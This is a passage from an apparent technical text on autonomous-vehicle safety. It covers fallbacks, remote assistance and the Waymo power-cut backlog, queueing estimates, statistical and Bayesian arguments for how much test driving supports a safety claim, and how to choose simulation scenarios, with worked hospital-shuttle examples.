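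The designers can treat the fallback as one more command and ask when it would be unsafe, as they did for "depart". After a collision, moving could injure someone under the shuttle, and staying put could block an ambulance. A sensible default would be to stay still after any contact until someone has looked underneath. On a campus, a porter could usually get there within a few minutes, and the designers could give staff a way to move the shuttle after checking.

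### Software that adapts itself

A monitor with a fallback usually has only two modes, normal operation and the backup. Self-adaptive software can choose among more responses while it keeps running. In *The Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Troya and colleagues describe the usual design as a loop of four steps that draw on shared knowledge about the system and its goals.

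Heavy rain is a suitable case for the shuttles. At present the designers set one speed limit, 15 km/h, for all rain between 4 and 10 mm/h, on the assumption that the sensors then detect pedestrians at 12 metres. An adaptive shuttle could instead do the following:

1. Monitor: record how far away it first detects lamp posts whose positions are on its map.
2. Analyse: compare that distance with the distance it needs to stop.
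3. Plan: choose a speed at which it could stop in time.
4. Execute: apply the new speed limit, then start again.

If the shuttle detected lamp posts at 15 metres, it could travel at 21 km/h, because it can stop from that speed in about 14 metres. Patients would get to their appointments faster. The shuttle would also slow down if mud on a sensor shortened its detection range, which the fixed limit does not account for.

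The designers chose to use the distance at which the shuttle detects lamp posts as a substitute for the distance at which it detects pedestrians. If the sensors detected a patient in a dark coat only at 10 metres, the shuttle would be going too fast even though every step of the loop had worked as intended. The shuttle cannot directly measure how far away it detects pedestrians, because it has no record of the ones it misses.

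Cámara and colleagues list many other sources of uncertainty in adaptive software. Designers may give the software too few responses and may overlook important states of the environment. A response may also take an unpredictable time to work, as when a busy news website starts an extra server. These uncertainties can make one another worse. If a shuttle's measurements are inaccurate and the designers were unsure what safety margin to require, the two problems together could matter more than either would alone.

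In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) want automated vehicles to adapt their driving to their remaining capabilities. They note that such decisions can take seconds, which can be too long in an emergency, so a vehicle may also need a faster fallback for critical errors.

The designers can make mistakes less harmful by restricting what the software may change. If the shuttle may go slower than 15 km/h in heavy rain but never faster, an error in judging visibility cannot make it exceed the speed set by the fixed rule. It would lose the chance to go at 21 km/h, which seems acceptable until the designers have better evidence about dark coats.

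### Asking a remote assistant

A remote assistant can answer questions that designers never anticipated. This still matters for large companies, since The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 US cities, keep meeting situations for which they have no script. In his essay on edge cases, Koopman argues that the safety of this arrangement depends on four conditions:

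1. The vehicle must recognise that it needs help. If it does not, the assistant never hears about the problem.
2. The assistant must understand the situation. This may require a recording of what happened earlier, for example to find out whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit.
3. The assistant must have the time and the means to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the vehicle remotely.
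4. Assistants must rarely make dangerous mistakes. If a vehicle asks because it cannot tell whether a light is red, it has no way to correct a wrong answer.

In the Cruise crash, the remote assistants had a video of the impact, but the taxi moved before they could reply. Supervisors who must take over from automation are similarly short of time, but a remote assistant may also not have been watching the scene beforehand.

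These conditions apply to one vehicle and one assistant. A fleet also needs enough assistants free at the same time, and Koopman urges companies to plan for events, such as power cuts, that leave many vehicles needing help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at around the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars pull over.

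The cars could evidently handle a dark signal in most cases. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and found that they worked during smaller power cuts. The rule was reasonable for a smaller fleet but became a problem as the fleet grew. Waymo does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders cannot tell how overloaded the staff were.

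The law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo published its account. The power cut might have disrupted the cars' wireless connections, the cars might have rejected what the assistants proposed, or Waymo might have handled the requests in a poor order. He also noticed that some cars were blocking others. An assistant may then need to free a particular car first, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately.

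San Francisco had more gridlock on 4 July 2026, when over 100,000 people came for the fireworks. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor attributed much of the disruption to Waymo's cars and linked it to the December power cut. He cited reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety workers had not worked as designed, and asked California to require a working override and proof that the cars can handle large-scale incidents. Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency responders.

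### How many assistants do the shuttles need?

Suppose the hospital employs four remote assistants, and each of the 20 shuttles sends two requests for help an hour. If these 40 requests take an average of three minutes each, they add up to two hours of work every hour, so on average two of the four assistants are busy.

Some requests will still have to wait, because they do not arrive evenly. Engineers can calculate how many with the Erlang C formula, which telephone companies use to plan call centres. It assumes that requests arrive independently of one another and that the time each takes follows an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones. For *c* assistants and an average of *a* requests in progress, the formula first calculates

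*B* = (*aᶜ* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*).

It then adds the terms *aᵏ* / *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1 to get *S*. The chance that a request has to wait is *B* / (*S* + *B*). With *a* = 2 and *c* = 4, *B* is 1.33 and *S* is 6.33, so about 17% of requests wait. The mean wait over all requests is this chance multiplied by three minutes and divided by *c* − *a*, which comes to 16 seconds. The requests that have to wait do so for an average of 90 seconds before reaching an assistant.

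A mean wait of sixteen seconds seems acceptable, but it is sensitive to the number of requests. If each shuttle made three requests an hour instead of two, the mean wait would rise to about 92 seconds. At more than four requests per shuttle an hour, the assistants could not keep up.

The assumption of independence fails completely in a power cut. If all 20 shuttles ask at once and every request takes exactly three minutes, the assistants answer four immediately, four more after three minutes, and so on. The last four shuttles wait 12 minutes. Extra staff help much less in this case than on an ordinary day:

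| Assistants | Independent requests that wait | Mean wait over all independent requests | Longest wait if all 20 ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 80 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 4 | 17% | 16 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 5 | 6% | 4 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | Almost none | 3 minutes |

The hospital would have to pay ten people, most of them idle on a normal day, to reduce the longest wait to three minutes. Reducing the number of questions would be cheaper. One assistant could confirm that the power is out and give all 20 shuttles the same instruction, which would take about three minutes in total. Similarly, Waymo now gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. But one wrong answer would affect the whole fleet, so a second assistant should probably check it.

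The assistants should also answer the most urgent requests first. A shuttle blocking the ambulance entrance should be helped before one parked at a stop, but the control room's software can put it first only if the designers have made the shuttles report where they are stuck.

None of this helps if the power cut also disables the data link. After dark, a power cut would also turn off the street lights, and all 20 shuttles would leave their ODD at once. The designers could have each shuttle continue to the nearest stop at 10 km/h without human approval. At that speed it would need only about 4 metres to brake to a halt, but the designers would have to test beforehand how well its sensors detect people on an unlit road.

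## Working out how much testing supports a safety claim

Engineers can find out in a few nights how well the shuttles detect people on an unlit road, because they can stage the situation as often as they like. Showing that the shuttles rarely injure anyone takes much longer, because injuries should almost never happen. The distance the shuttles must drive depends on how rare injuries need to be and how sure the engineers want to be.

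### The failure-free distance

Suppose the manufacturer and the hospital agree that the shuttles may injure at most one person per 10 million km. The usual calculation assumes that injuries follow a Poisson process, meaning that they happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is *A* injuries per kilometre, the chance of driving one kilometre without an injury is 1 − *A*. The chance of driving *d* kilometres without one is (1 − *A*)ᵈ, which is almost exactly *e*⁻ᴬᵈ when *A* is small.

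As in the tests with participants, 95% confidence leaves shuttles just over the limit a 5% chance of passing by luck. The engineers therefore choose a distance for which *e*⁻ᴬᵈ = 0.05. For any confidence *C*, the distance is

*d* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *A*.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the shuttles would have to drive about 30 million km without injuring anyone, which would take the whole fleet 23 years. For 99% confidence, they would have to do the same for 46 million km, which would take 35 years.

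The formula also gives the injury rate that a given period of injury-free operation can support. After a first year without an injury, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence only that the shuttles injure fewer than three people a year on average. The agreed limit is much lower, at about one person every seven and a half years.

A perfect record is a harsh requirement, so the engineers might plan a longer test that allows an injury or two:

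| Injuries allowed | Distance for 95% confidence | Time for the whole fleet | Chance that shuttles twice as safe as required pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million km | 23 years | 22% |
| 1 | 47 million km | 36 years | 31% |
| 2 | 63 million km | 48 years | 39% |

Even shuttles twice as safe as required would usually fail all three tests. The 95% means that shuttles that are not safe enough would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that shuttles that pass have a 95% chance of being safe enough.

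### From 275 million miles on paper to 270 million on the road

The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which applied it to deaths on US roads. Traffic there killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

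Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because it would require data on about 96 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before that many occurred. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. Crashes causing serious injury or death were down by 95%. In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Loupia (2026) notes that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

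The company chose the human benchmark itself. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that human crash rates vary a lot and that companies have a reason to pick one that makes their systems look safer. For example, a company might compare its own driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study in which the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

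The evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths and has not changed over those miles. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also see limits in the data, because catastrophic crashes are rare and the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

### Why this evidence comes too late for the first release

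Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023, when its driverless service was already running. A million miles without a death supports only a claim of fewer than three deaths per million miles, which is 275 times the human rate, so nobody could have known from mileage alone that the cars would prove safe.

Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and judges readiness for release by other methods. Its driving record is a good reason to keep its cars on the road. But whoever approved the first release had to rely on design analysis, simulation and supervised driving, and the maker of a new vehicle must do the same today. The hospital cannot use Waymo's record to justify shuttles with different software and sensors.

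### ISO 21448's emergency-braking example

When events are more common, engineers can test them in a reasonable time. ISO 21448, the standard for vehicle hazards that arise without a fault, gives an example based on automatic emergency braking. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct it in three main steps.

The first step is to choose a benchmark. If the system brakes the car for no reason, the vehicle behind may hit it. Since the system exists to prevent rear-end collisions, the standard's example requires that it brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause such collisions. This benchmark is cautious because most needless braking does not lead to a collision, but it is also generous because the system cannot prevent every rear-end collision that humans would cause.

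Next, the engineers turn the benchmark into an acceptance criterion, a number the system must meet. They divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year to get the average distance between collisions. They can multiply this distance by a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

Finally, they convert the criterion into a validation target, the test result that would show the system meets it. Here the target is a distance driven without needless braking, calculated with the same formula as for the shuttles. ISO's example uses a confidence of only 67%, so about a third of systems that just miss the criterion would pass.

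For the shuttles, the engineers could use falls by standing passengers as the benchmark. Suppose hard braking by drivers of the hospital's present minibuses causes one such fall per 200,000 km. With a safety factor of 2, the shuttles may brake needlessly at most once per 400,000 km. The validation target at 95% confidence is then 1.2 million km, which the fleet would take about 11 months to drive.

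If a shuttle brakes needlessly during the test, the system fails the test. The engineers must then start a new test rather than extend the current one, and must first change the system if the event could have been serious. Suppose they had planned for no events but, after seeing one, extended the test to the distance that would have allowed one. A system that just misses the criterion would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it could pass at either distance.

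The same method gives test distances too long to drive before release when it is applied to a fully driverless vehicle and serious injuries. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft ISO document suggesting that cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. That amount of testing is feasible, but it does not follow from the calculation.

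### Can engineers get by with less driving?

The target of 1.2 million km is based on the assumption that every needless braking makes someone fall. If only one in ten does, the shuttles may brake needlessly ten times as often for the same number of falls, and the target drops to 120,000 km, or 33 days. Betschinske and colleagues consider this method well defined, but its result depends on the accuracy of the one-in-ten estimate. If the engineers based that estimate on ordinary bus passengers and one in four hospital patients would fall, they should have driven 300,000 km.

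Engineers can also estimate the rate of needless braking in two steps. A shuttle brakes needlessly only if its software first predicts a collision that would not have happened. These false predictions may be much more frequent than needless braking, so engineers can measure their rate sooner and then estimate separately how often one leads to braking. The two estimates' chances of error add up, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence support a combined claim at 95%.

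The other methods that Betschinske and colleagues reviewed have their own difficulties:

| Method | What the engineers would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Test the camera and the lidar separately, then combine the results | Fog may defeat both at once |
| Sequential testing | Check the results continuously and stop when they are clear enough | At 99% confidence, a version with a shorter minimum distance would fail even a better system than required over 92% of the time |
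| Bayesian statistics | Count experience with earlier products | No standard way exists to turn that experience into numbers |
| Demanding routes | Drive mostly where trouble is likely and correct for the bias | The review found no example of this correction in road testing |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolate from near misses to collisions | The answer depends heavily on how engineers measure a near miss |
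| Replaying recordings | Run new software on old sensor data | New or repositioned sensors would have recorded something different |
| Scenario-based testing | Stage chosen situations in simulation or on a track | Nobody has settled how many situations are enough |

They conclude that every method has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace test driving. They admit that their ratings are subjective. Some methods lack only worked examples, while others rest on a step that nobody knows how to justify. They think it is most important to develop the methods that study the events leading up to a hazard. This seems right, because engineers will have learned why their shuttles brake even if the statistics prove unconvincing.

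### Conservative Bayesian Inference

Unlike the Poisson calculation, Bayesian statistics takes into account what engineers knew before the test. An assessor first estimates how likely each possible injury rate is (the prior), then revises these estimates using the test results. This gives a probability that the shuttles are safe enough, which is what most people want to know.

A prior has to cover every possible failure rate, and no assessor knows enough to specify all of it. An assessor who chooses a distribution for convenience adds assumptions without evidence. When a test produces few failures or none, those assumptions can determine the conclusion.

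*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses Conservative Bayesian Inference to avoid this. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Among all priors consistent with those beliefs, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

Suppose the shuttles' assessor is 90% confident, before any driving, that they injure at most one person per billion km, which is 100 times better than the limit. The assessor has no view about the other 10%. In the worst prior, that 10% belongs to shuttles just over the limit, which are bad enough to make the claim false but good enough to produce a clean record fairly often. The 90% belongs to shuttles that injure exactly one person per billion km, the worst rate that the stated belief allows. After *d* kilometres without an injury, the assessor's confidence that the shuttles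 meet the limit is at least

0.9*e*⁻ᴳᵈ / (0.9*e*⁻ᴳᵈ + 0.1*e*⁻ᴬᵈ),

where *G* is one injury per billion km and *A* is one per 10 million. The distance needed to reach 95% depends strongly on the initial belief:

| Confidence before driving that the shuttles are 100 times better than the limit | Distance without an injury | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 million km | 5.7 years |
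| 50% | 30 million km | 23 years |
| 10% | 52 million km | 40 years |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for deaths on US roads. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles falls to 69 million with a strong initial belief and rises to 476 million with a weak one.

The assessor's final confidence arguably comes mostly from the initial belief, since nearly six years of driving raises it only from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on simulation, on checks of simple safety subsystems such as a monitor that can stop the vehicle, and on how often similar checks have proved right. A company building its first driverless shuttle has no such record. Still, the hospital can ask where the 90% came from, which is better than having the manufacturer's optimism hidden in a curve.

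A single injury greatly increases the amount of testing needed. The worst prior now assigns the 90% to almost perfect shuttles, for which an injury would be nearly impossible, so the injury is strong evidence that the shuttles belong to the bad 10%. If the assessor rules out only rates better than one injury per trillion km, the fleet would need about 123 million km in total, or 93 years, to reach 95%.

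Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be for another. If the hospital instead wanted to know the chance of getting through next year without an injury, the assessor would have to work out the worst prior again.

### Moving evidence to a new domain

Suppose a second hospital wants the same shuttles. It would be wasteful to ignore the first hospital's record and rash to accept all of it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a middle course based on Conservative Bayesian Inference. In their example, the same vehicle drives in the same city, first in autumn and winter and then in spring and summer. They want to show that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.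 They state three beliefs:

1. They are 80% confident that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
2. They are equally confident of the same figure for summer.
3. They are 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, they calculate a confidence of at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, after which it levels off. They conclude that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

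The paper omits the proof, and the figures look too high. The following prior satisfies all three beliefs:

| Weight | Chance of failure in a winter scenario | Chance of failure in a summer scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Very high | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

With this prior, 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer ones without a failure give only about 85% confidence, so 89.9% cannot be the guaranteed minimum. Using the exchange rate of 1,000 for 120 in a real safety case would be unwise, but the general idea that old evidence should count, though less than new evidence, is sound.

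The third row of the table also shows a limit to borrowing evidence. If the vehicle is perfect in winter but not good enough in summer, no amount of winter driving will reveal the problem. A very long clean record in winter even makes this case look more likely, because a vehicle that is perfect in winter is the most likely to produce such a record. With 10,000 winter scenarios instead of 1,000, the confidence under this prior falls to about 76%. Zhao and colleagues described such a record as "too good to be true" when they found the same effect in their earlier work.

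### Is the new domain really no worse?

A little doubt about whether a car is as safe in a new city as in the last one can greatly increase the testing it needs. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers there. If its assessors are certain that the car is no less safe in a second city, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessors start with no direct belief about the car's safety in the second city. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues improve on this approach by adding such a belief.

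Their evidence that summer is no worse is weak, however. Difficult scenarios may be less common in summer but more dangerous. If the vehicle fails only in difficult scenarios, summer is worse if the average difficult scenario is more than 1.56 times as likely to cause a failure in summer (14% divided by 9%). Low sun and crowds of children on holiday might make summer scenarios that much more dangerous.

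The engineers can also compare only the features they have thought of. A second campus might appear easier because it has less rain and no helicopter, but it might also have a nursery whose children cross the road in a line holding a rope, which the engineers had not considered.

A better check is to compare how often a fairly common fault occurs in both places. The fleet drives about 25,000 km a week. If the shuttles brake needlessly twice as often per kilometre on the new campus, the engineers will have reason to doubt their belief long before anyone is hurt.

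Waymo's record is just as uneven across cities. Of the roughly 220 million driverless miles Waymo had counted by March 2026, about 80.6 million were in Phoenix and only 5.4 million in Atlanta. At the company's average benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about one serious-injury crash in Atlanta over that distance, so even a record of no such crashes there would be weak evidence of safety. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the independent study's favourable result.

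### Does the testing resemble the service?

All these calculations assume that the injury rate during testing is also the rate in service. Suppose the shuttles injure one person per 20 million km in dry weather and one per million km in rain. If it rains during only 1% of testing, the average is one injury per 16.8 million km, comfortably within the limit. But it rains in 400 of each shuttle's 4,380 service hours, or about 9% of the time. In service the average would be one injury per 7.3 million km, which is over the limit, even though the rates in dry weather and in rain are the same as in testing.

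Supervision also affects how much test results show. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, companies almost always tested with a trained operator ready to take control. Developers can only estimate afterwards what would have happened if the operator had not stepped in. If the shuttles' attendants press the stop button 40 times during six months without an injury, the engineers have to examine all 40 occasions before they can count those months as evidence about shuttles with no attendant on board.

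### Independent failures and unchanged software

The Poisson calculation also assumes that one injury does not make another more likely. The 20 shuttles share the same software, so a single power cut or icy morning could cause several injuries. Shuttles at the agreed limit would injure three people on average in 30 million km. The chance of seeing no injuries over that distance would be 5% if injuries were independent, but 37% if they always happened three at a time, so a record with no injuries would be much weaker evidence of safety in the second case.

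Software that changes during the test is a more common problem. Koopman warns that every update might invalidate earlier experience, and updates may come every week. If the manufacturer updated the shuttles once a month, each version would drive only about 110,000 km. If nobody were injured over that distance, it would support a claim of fewer than one injury per 37,000 km. To combine the distances from different months, the engineers have to argue that each version is no worse than the last. This is the same belief they need when the shuttles move to a new campus, and it can be wrong in the same way.

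Freezing the software for 23 years would leave known defects in place, so a reasonable compromise is to keep the simple safety monitor unchanged for as long as possible and update the rest. Zhao and colleagues mention the unchanged monitor as a possible reason to treat the failure rate as roughly constant, but they accept that updating the driving system changes the mistakes the monitor has to catch.

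### What the test records leave out

A monitor that decides whether a shuttle should brake can make the mistake of braking for nothing or of missing a person. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, ask what happens if the log records that the monitor failed but not which mistake it made.

Omitting the type of mistake from the log makes no difference until there is a failure, but after a single failure the difference can be enormous. In one example, a monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions and then a mistake. If the assessor knows the type of mistake, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. If the log omits the type, the calculation requires only about a thousandth as many. With weaker initial beliefs, only an assessor who doesn't know the type can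 ever regain the lost confidence.

An assessor who knows less about a failure can be less cautious as a result. Suppose the assessor thinks that a good monitor would make only false alarms. If the monitor then misses a pedestrian, it is probably not a good one, but an assessor who reads only "one failure" cannot draw that conclusion. A method that guarantees caution does so only for the evidence it receives.

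When the type is missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend doing the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest resulting confidence. Recording the type avoids these extra calculations, but it can be hard. For example, if a shuttle brakes and nobody is hurt, someone has to work out whether it would otherwise have hit anyone.

They also test the assumption of independence. If the assessor doubts this assumption at all, confidence rises at first as the record without failures grows, but eventually falls, because the monitor may simply have had a long run of easy conditions.

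### Starting with a small release

Since nobody can drive 30 million km before release, the hospital could begin with a few shuttles and add more as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this in which each stage depends on a conservative estimate from the previous stage.

Two shuttles would drive about 10,800 km in their first month. Even if they were ten times more dangerous than the limit allows, the chance of an injury that month would be about 1%. The full fleet would injure an average of 1.3 people a year if it were equally dangerous.

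A month without an injury would be almost no evidence of whether the shuttles meet the limit, so the hospital should not add the other 18 on that basis. It would do better to wait about 11 months, until the two shuttles had driven the 120,000 km needed to check for needless braking. It would also need to know how many kinds of situation they had encountered.

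## Choosing test scenarios and estimating what they miss

In a month of driving, two shuttles will pass hundreds of cyclists but may never come across a patient who has collapsed in the road. Engineers can stage that situation with a dummy in an afternoon. They call this scenario-based testing. It shows how the shuttles handle the situations engineers have listed, but estimating how often the shuttles will meet one that isn't listed takes a different kind of calculation.

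### From a sentence to a test

The shuttles' engineers might work in five steps:

1. They collect or invent a scenario, such as "a pedestrian steps out in front of the shuttle in the rain".
2. They choose the parameters that matter and give each a range. The rain might fall at 4 to 10 mm/h, and the pedestrian might appear 5 to 30 metres ahead.
3. They pick combinations of values to test.
4. They run these in simulation and repeat some on a test track.
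5. They weight the results by how often each scenario occurs in use.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) call the sentence in the first step a functional scenario. Adding parameter ranges makes it a logical scenario, and choosing a value for every parameter makes it a concrete one. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 concrete scenarios. At five minutes per scenario, a track team working day and night would need 347 days to run them all, so most testing happens in simulation.

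Engineers usually test only a sample of the possible scenarios. If they draw each parameter separately, they may miss combinations that occur in reality, such as heavy rain and people hurrying with their heads down. A search algorithm that steers towards near-collisions finds failures faster, but the failure rate in those tests will be far higher than the rate in service. Engineers can correct for this only if they know how strongly the search was biased towards difficult cases.

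### What each source of scenarios leaves out

| Source | What it is good for | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and local staff | Dangers that no vehicle has yet recorded | Whatever nobody thinks of, and how often anything happens |
| Recorded drives | Ordinary behaviour and its frequency | Very rare events, and how people will react to a driverless shuttle |
| Cameras at fixed points | Everything that happens at one junction | Everywhere else |
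| Crash reports | Events serious enough to hurt someone | Dangers that human drivers routinely avoid |
| Computer-generated scenes | Combinations that nobody has recorded | Whatever the generator cannot represent, and how often anything happens |

Researchers rely most on test cases generated by simulators. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real ones. Simulators generated test cases in 157 of the studies, while 63 used recorded or replayed cases.

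Reichenbächer and colleagues want to use customers' cars to measure how often scenarios occur, because they doubt that cameras at fixed points can represent traffic as a whole. A car cannot store or transmit everything it senses, so their method reduces each drive to a series of actions, such as following another vehicle or changing lane, with an equation for each movement. Software can then recreate the drive in simulation from this summary. The summary can contain only the actions in its vocabulary, so someone who drops flowers in the road and turns back for them might be recorded only as a slow pedestrian.

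Replaying a recorded drive has another weakness, because the other road users often repeat their recorded movements. If the simulated shuttle brakes where the recorded minibus kept going, the cyclist behind will ride into the shuttle. Engineers can program the cyclist to react, but then they have to guess how cyclists react to a driverless shuttle.

### Weighting failures by how often they would happen

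Suppose the engineers simulate a pedestrian stepping out 1,000 times in each of three conditions and count the near misses:

| Condition | Near misses in 1,000 tests | Share of such events in service | Contribution to the rate in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 1 | 80% | 0.08% |
| Rain | 20 | 9% | 0.18% |
| Dry, after dark | 10 | 11% | 0.11% |

The near-miss rate across all 3,000 tests is about 1%, but the weighted rate is 0.37%. Rain accounts for about half of the weighted rate, although it makes up only 9% of the events. Without the shares in the third column, the engineers could report that they had tested all three conditions, but not how risky the shuttles would be. Zhao and colleagues likewise point out that full coverage of any list leaves the remaining risk unknown.

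The benefit of fixing a fault also depends on how often it causes failures. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. A test team could fix dozens of these faults without making the software noticeably more reliable.

Choosing scenarios is better than sampling situations as they naturally occur for finding some defects, but worse for finding others. Suppose the engineers have time for 10,000 tests and divide them equally among 100 logical scenarios. A defect affects only one of the scenarios and shows up in 2% of its tests. With 100 tests of that scenario, they have a 13% chance of missing the defect. If the scenario makes up 0.1% of service, natural sampling would include it about ten times and miss the defect 82% of the time. If it makes up 10% of service, natural sampling would include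 it about 1,000 times and almost certainly find the defect. The shuttles need both kinds of testing because nobody knows beforehand whether a defect affects a rare scenario or a common one.

### How closely does a test suite resemble service?

Engineers can use the total variation distance to measure how far a set of tests departs from real use. They compare each condition's share of the tests with its share of real use, add up the differences and halve the total. The distance is 0% when the shares match exactly and 100% when no condition appears in both. The three conditions in the table each received a third of the tests, so the differences are about 47, 24 and 22 percentage points and the distance is 47%.

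A large distance is not necessarily a fault, since these engineers tested rain heavily on purpose and the weighting corrects for it. The distance is more useful when they want to treat an unweighted failure rate as a forecast, or when it shows that they have hardly tested a common condition.

Engineers can only estimate how common each condition is in service. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, therefore calculate a range for the distance between the test suite and service conditions. They start with a belief about how common each condition is, update it with observations, and repeat the calculation for weaker and stronger versions of the initial belief. A wide range means the engineers need more data from the place where the system will operate.

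In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, five factors with two levels each, such as day or night, give 32 combinations. They generated 1,600 artificial scenarios with extra bad weather, darkness and heavy traffic, and estimated the suite's distance from real driving at only 0.1% to 0.5%. That is suspiciously small for a suite designed to be harder than real driving. They describe no separate observations from service, and their formula gives almost exactly these distances if the suite's own scenarios are used as the observations. If that is what they did, they compared the suite mostly with itself, and its distance from their initial belief was about 37%. They warn that a suite and its reference data often come from the same recordings and can share the same biases. The method is reasonable, but the shuttles' engineers would have to count conditions on the campus independently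 of their tests.

### Is the simulator realistic enough?

When a simulator is easier than real driving, the vehicle passes tests it would fail on the road, which gives engineers false confidence. A simulator that is harder than real driving produces false alarms, and engineers waste time on problems that do not exist. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to report how often each error happens, since a missed failure usually matters more than a false alarm.

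Few studies come close to measuring this. Of the 235 in the review, 107 compared sensor data or what the software perceived, but only 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. More realistic images may not change what a vehicle does, but a tiny timing error can. If a simulator delivers each camera image a tenth of a second early, a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h has an extra 0.7 metres in which to stop, which could let it pass a test in which it would otherwise have collided.

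Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that how realistic a simulation needs to be depends on its purpose. A simple simulator may be good enough to test how a shuttle plans its route but useless for testing whether its camera can recognise a wet umbrella. The engineers also warned that simplified scenes can omit objects that turn out to matter.

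Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates directly. In their worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but calculate only 83%. Running another 2,000 simulations raises this to 91%, which is still too low. The simulator passes only after its developers improve it and it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs.

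This is a sensible check for near misses but a weak one for injuries. If 500 road scenarios and 2,000 simulations both produced no injuries, the rates would match whether or not the simulator was accurate. Equal rates can also come from different failures. For example, a shuttle might fail to detect cyclists on the road and brake too late for wheelchairs in the simulator.

### Scenes generated by world models

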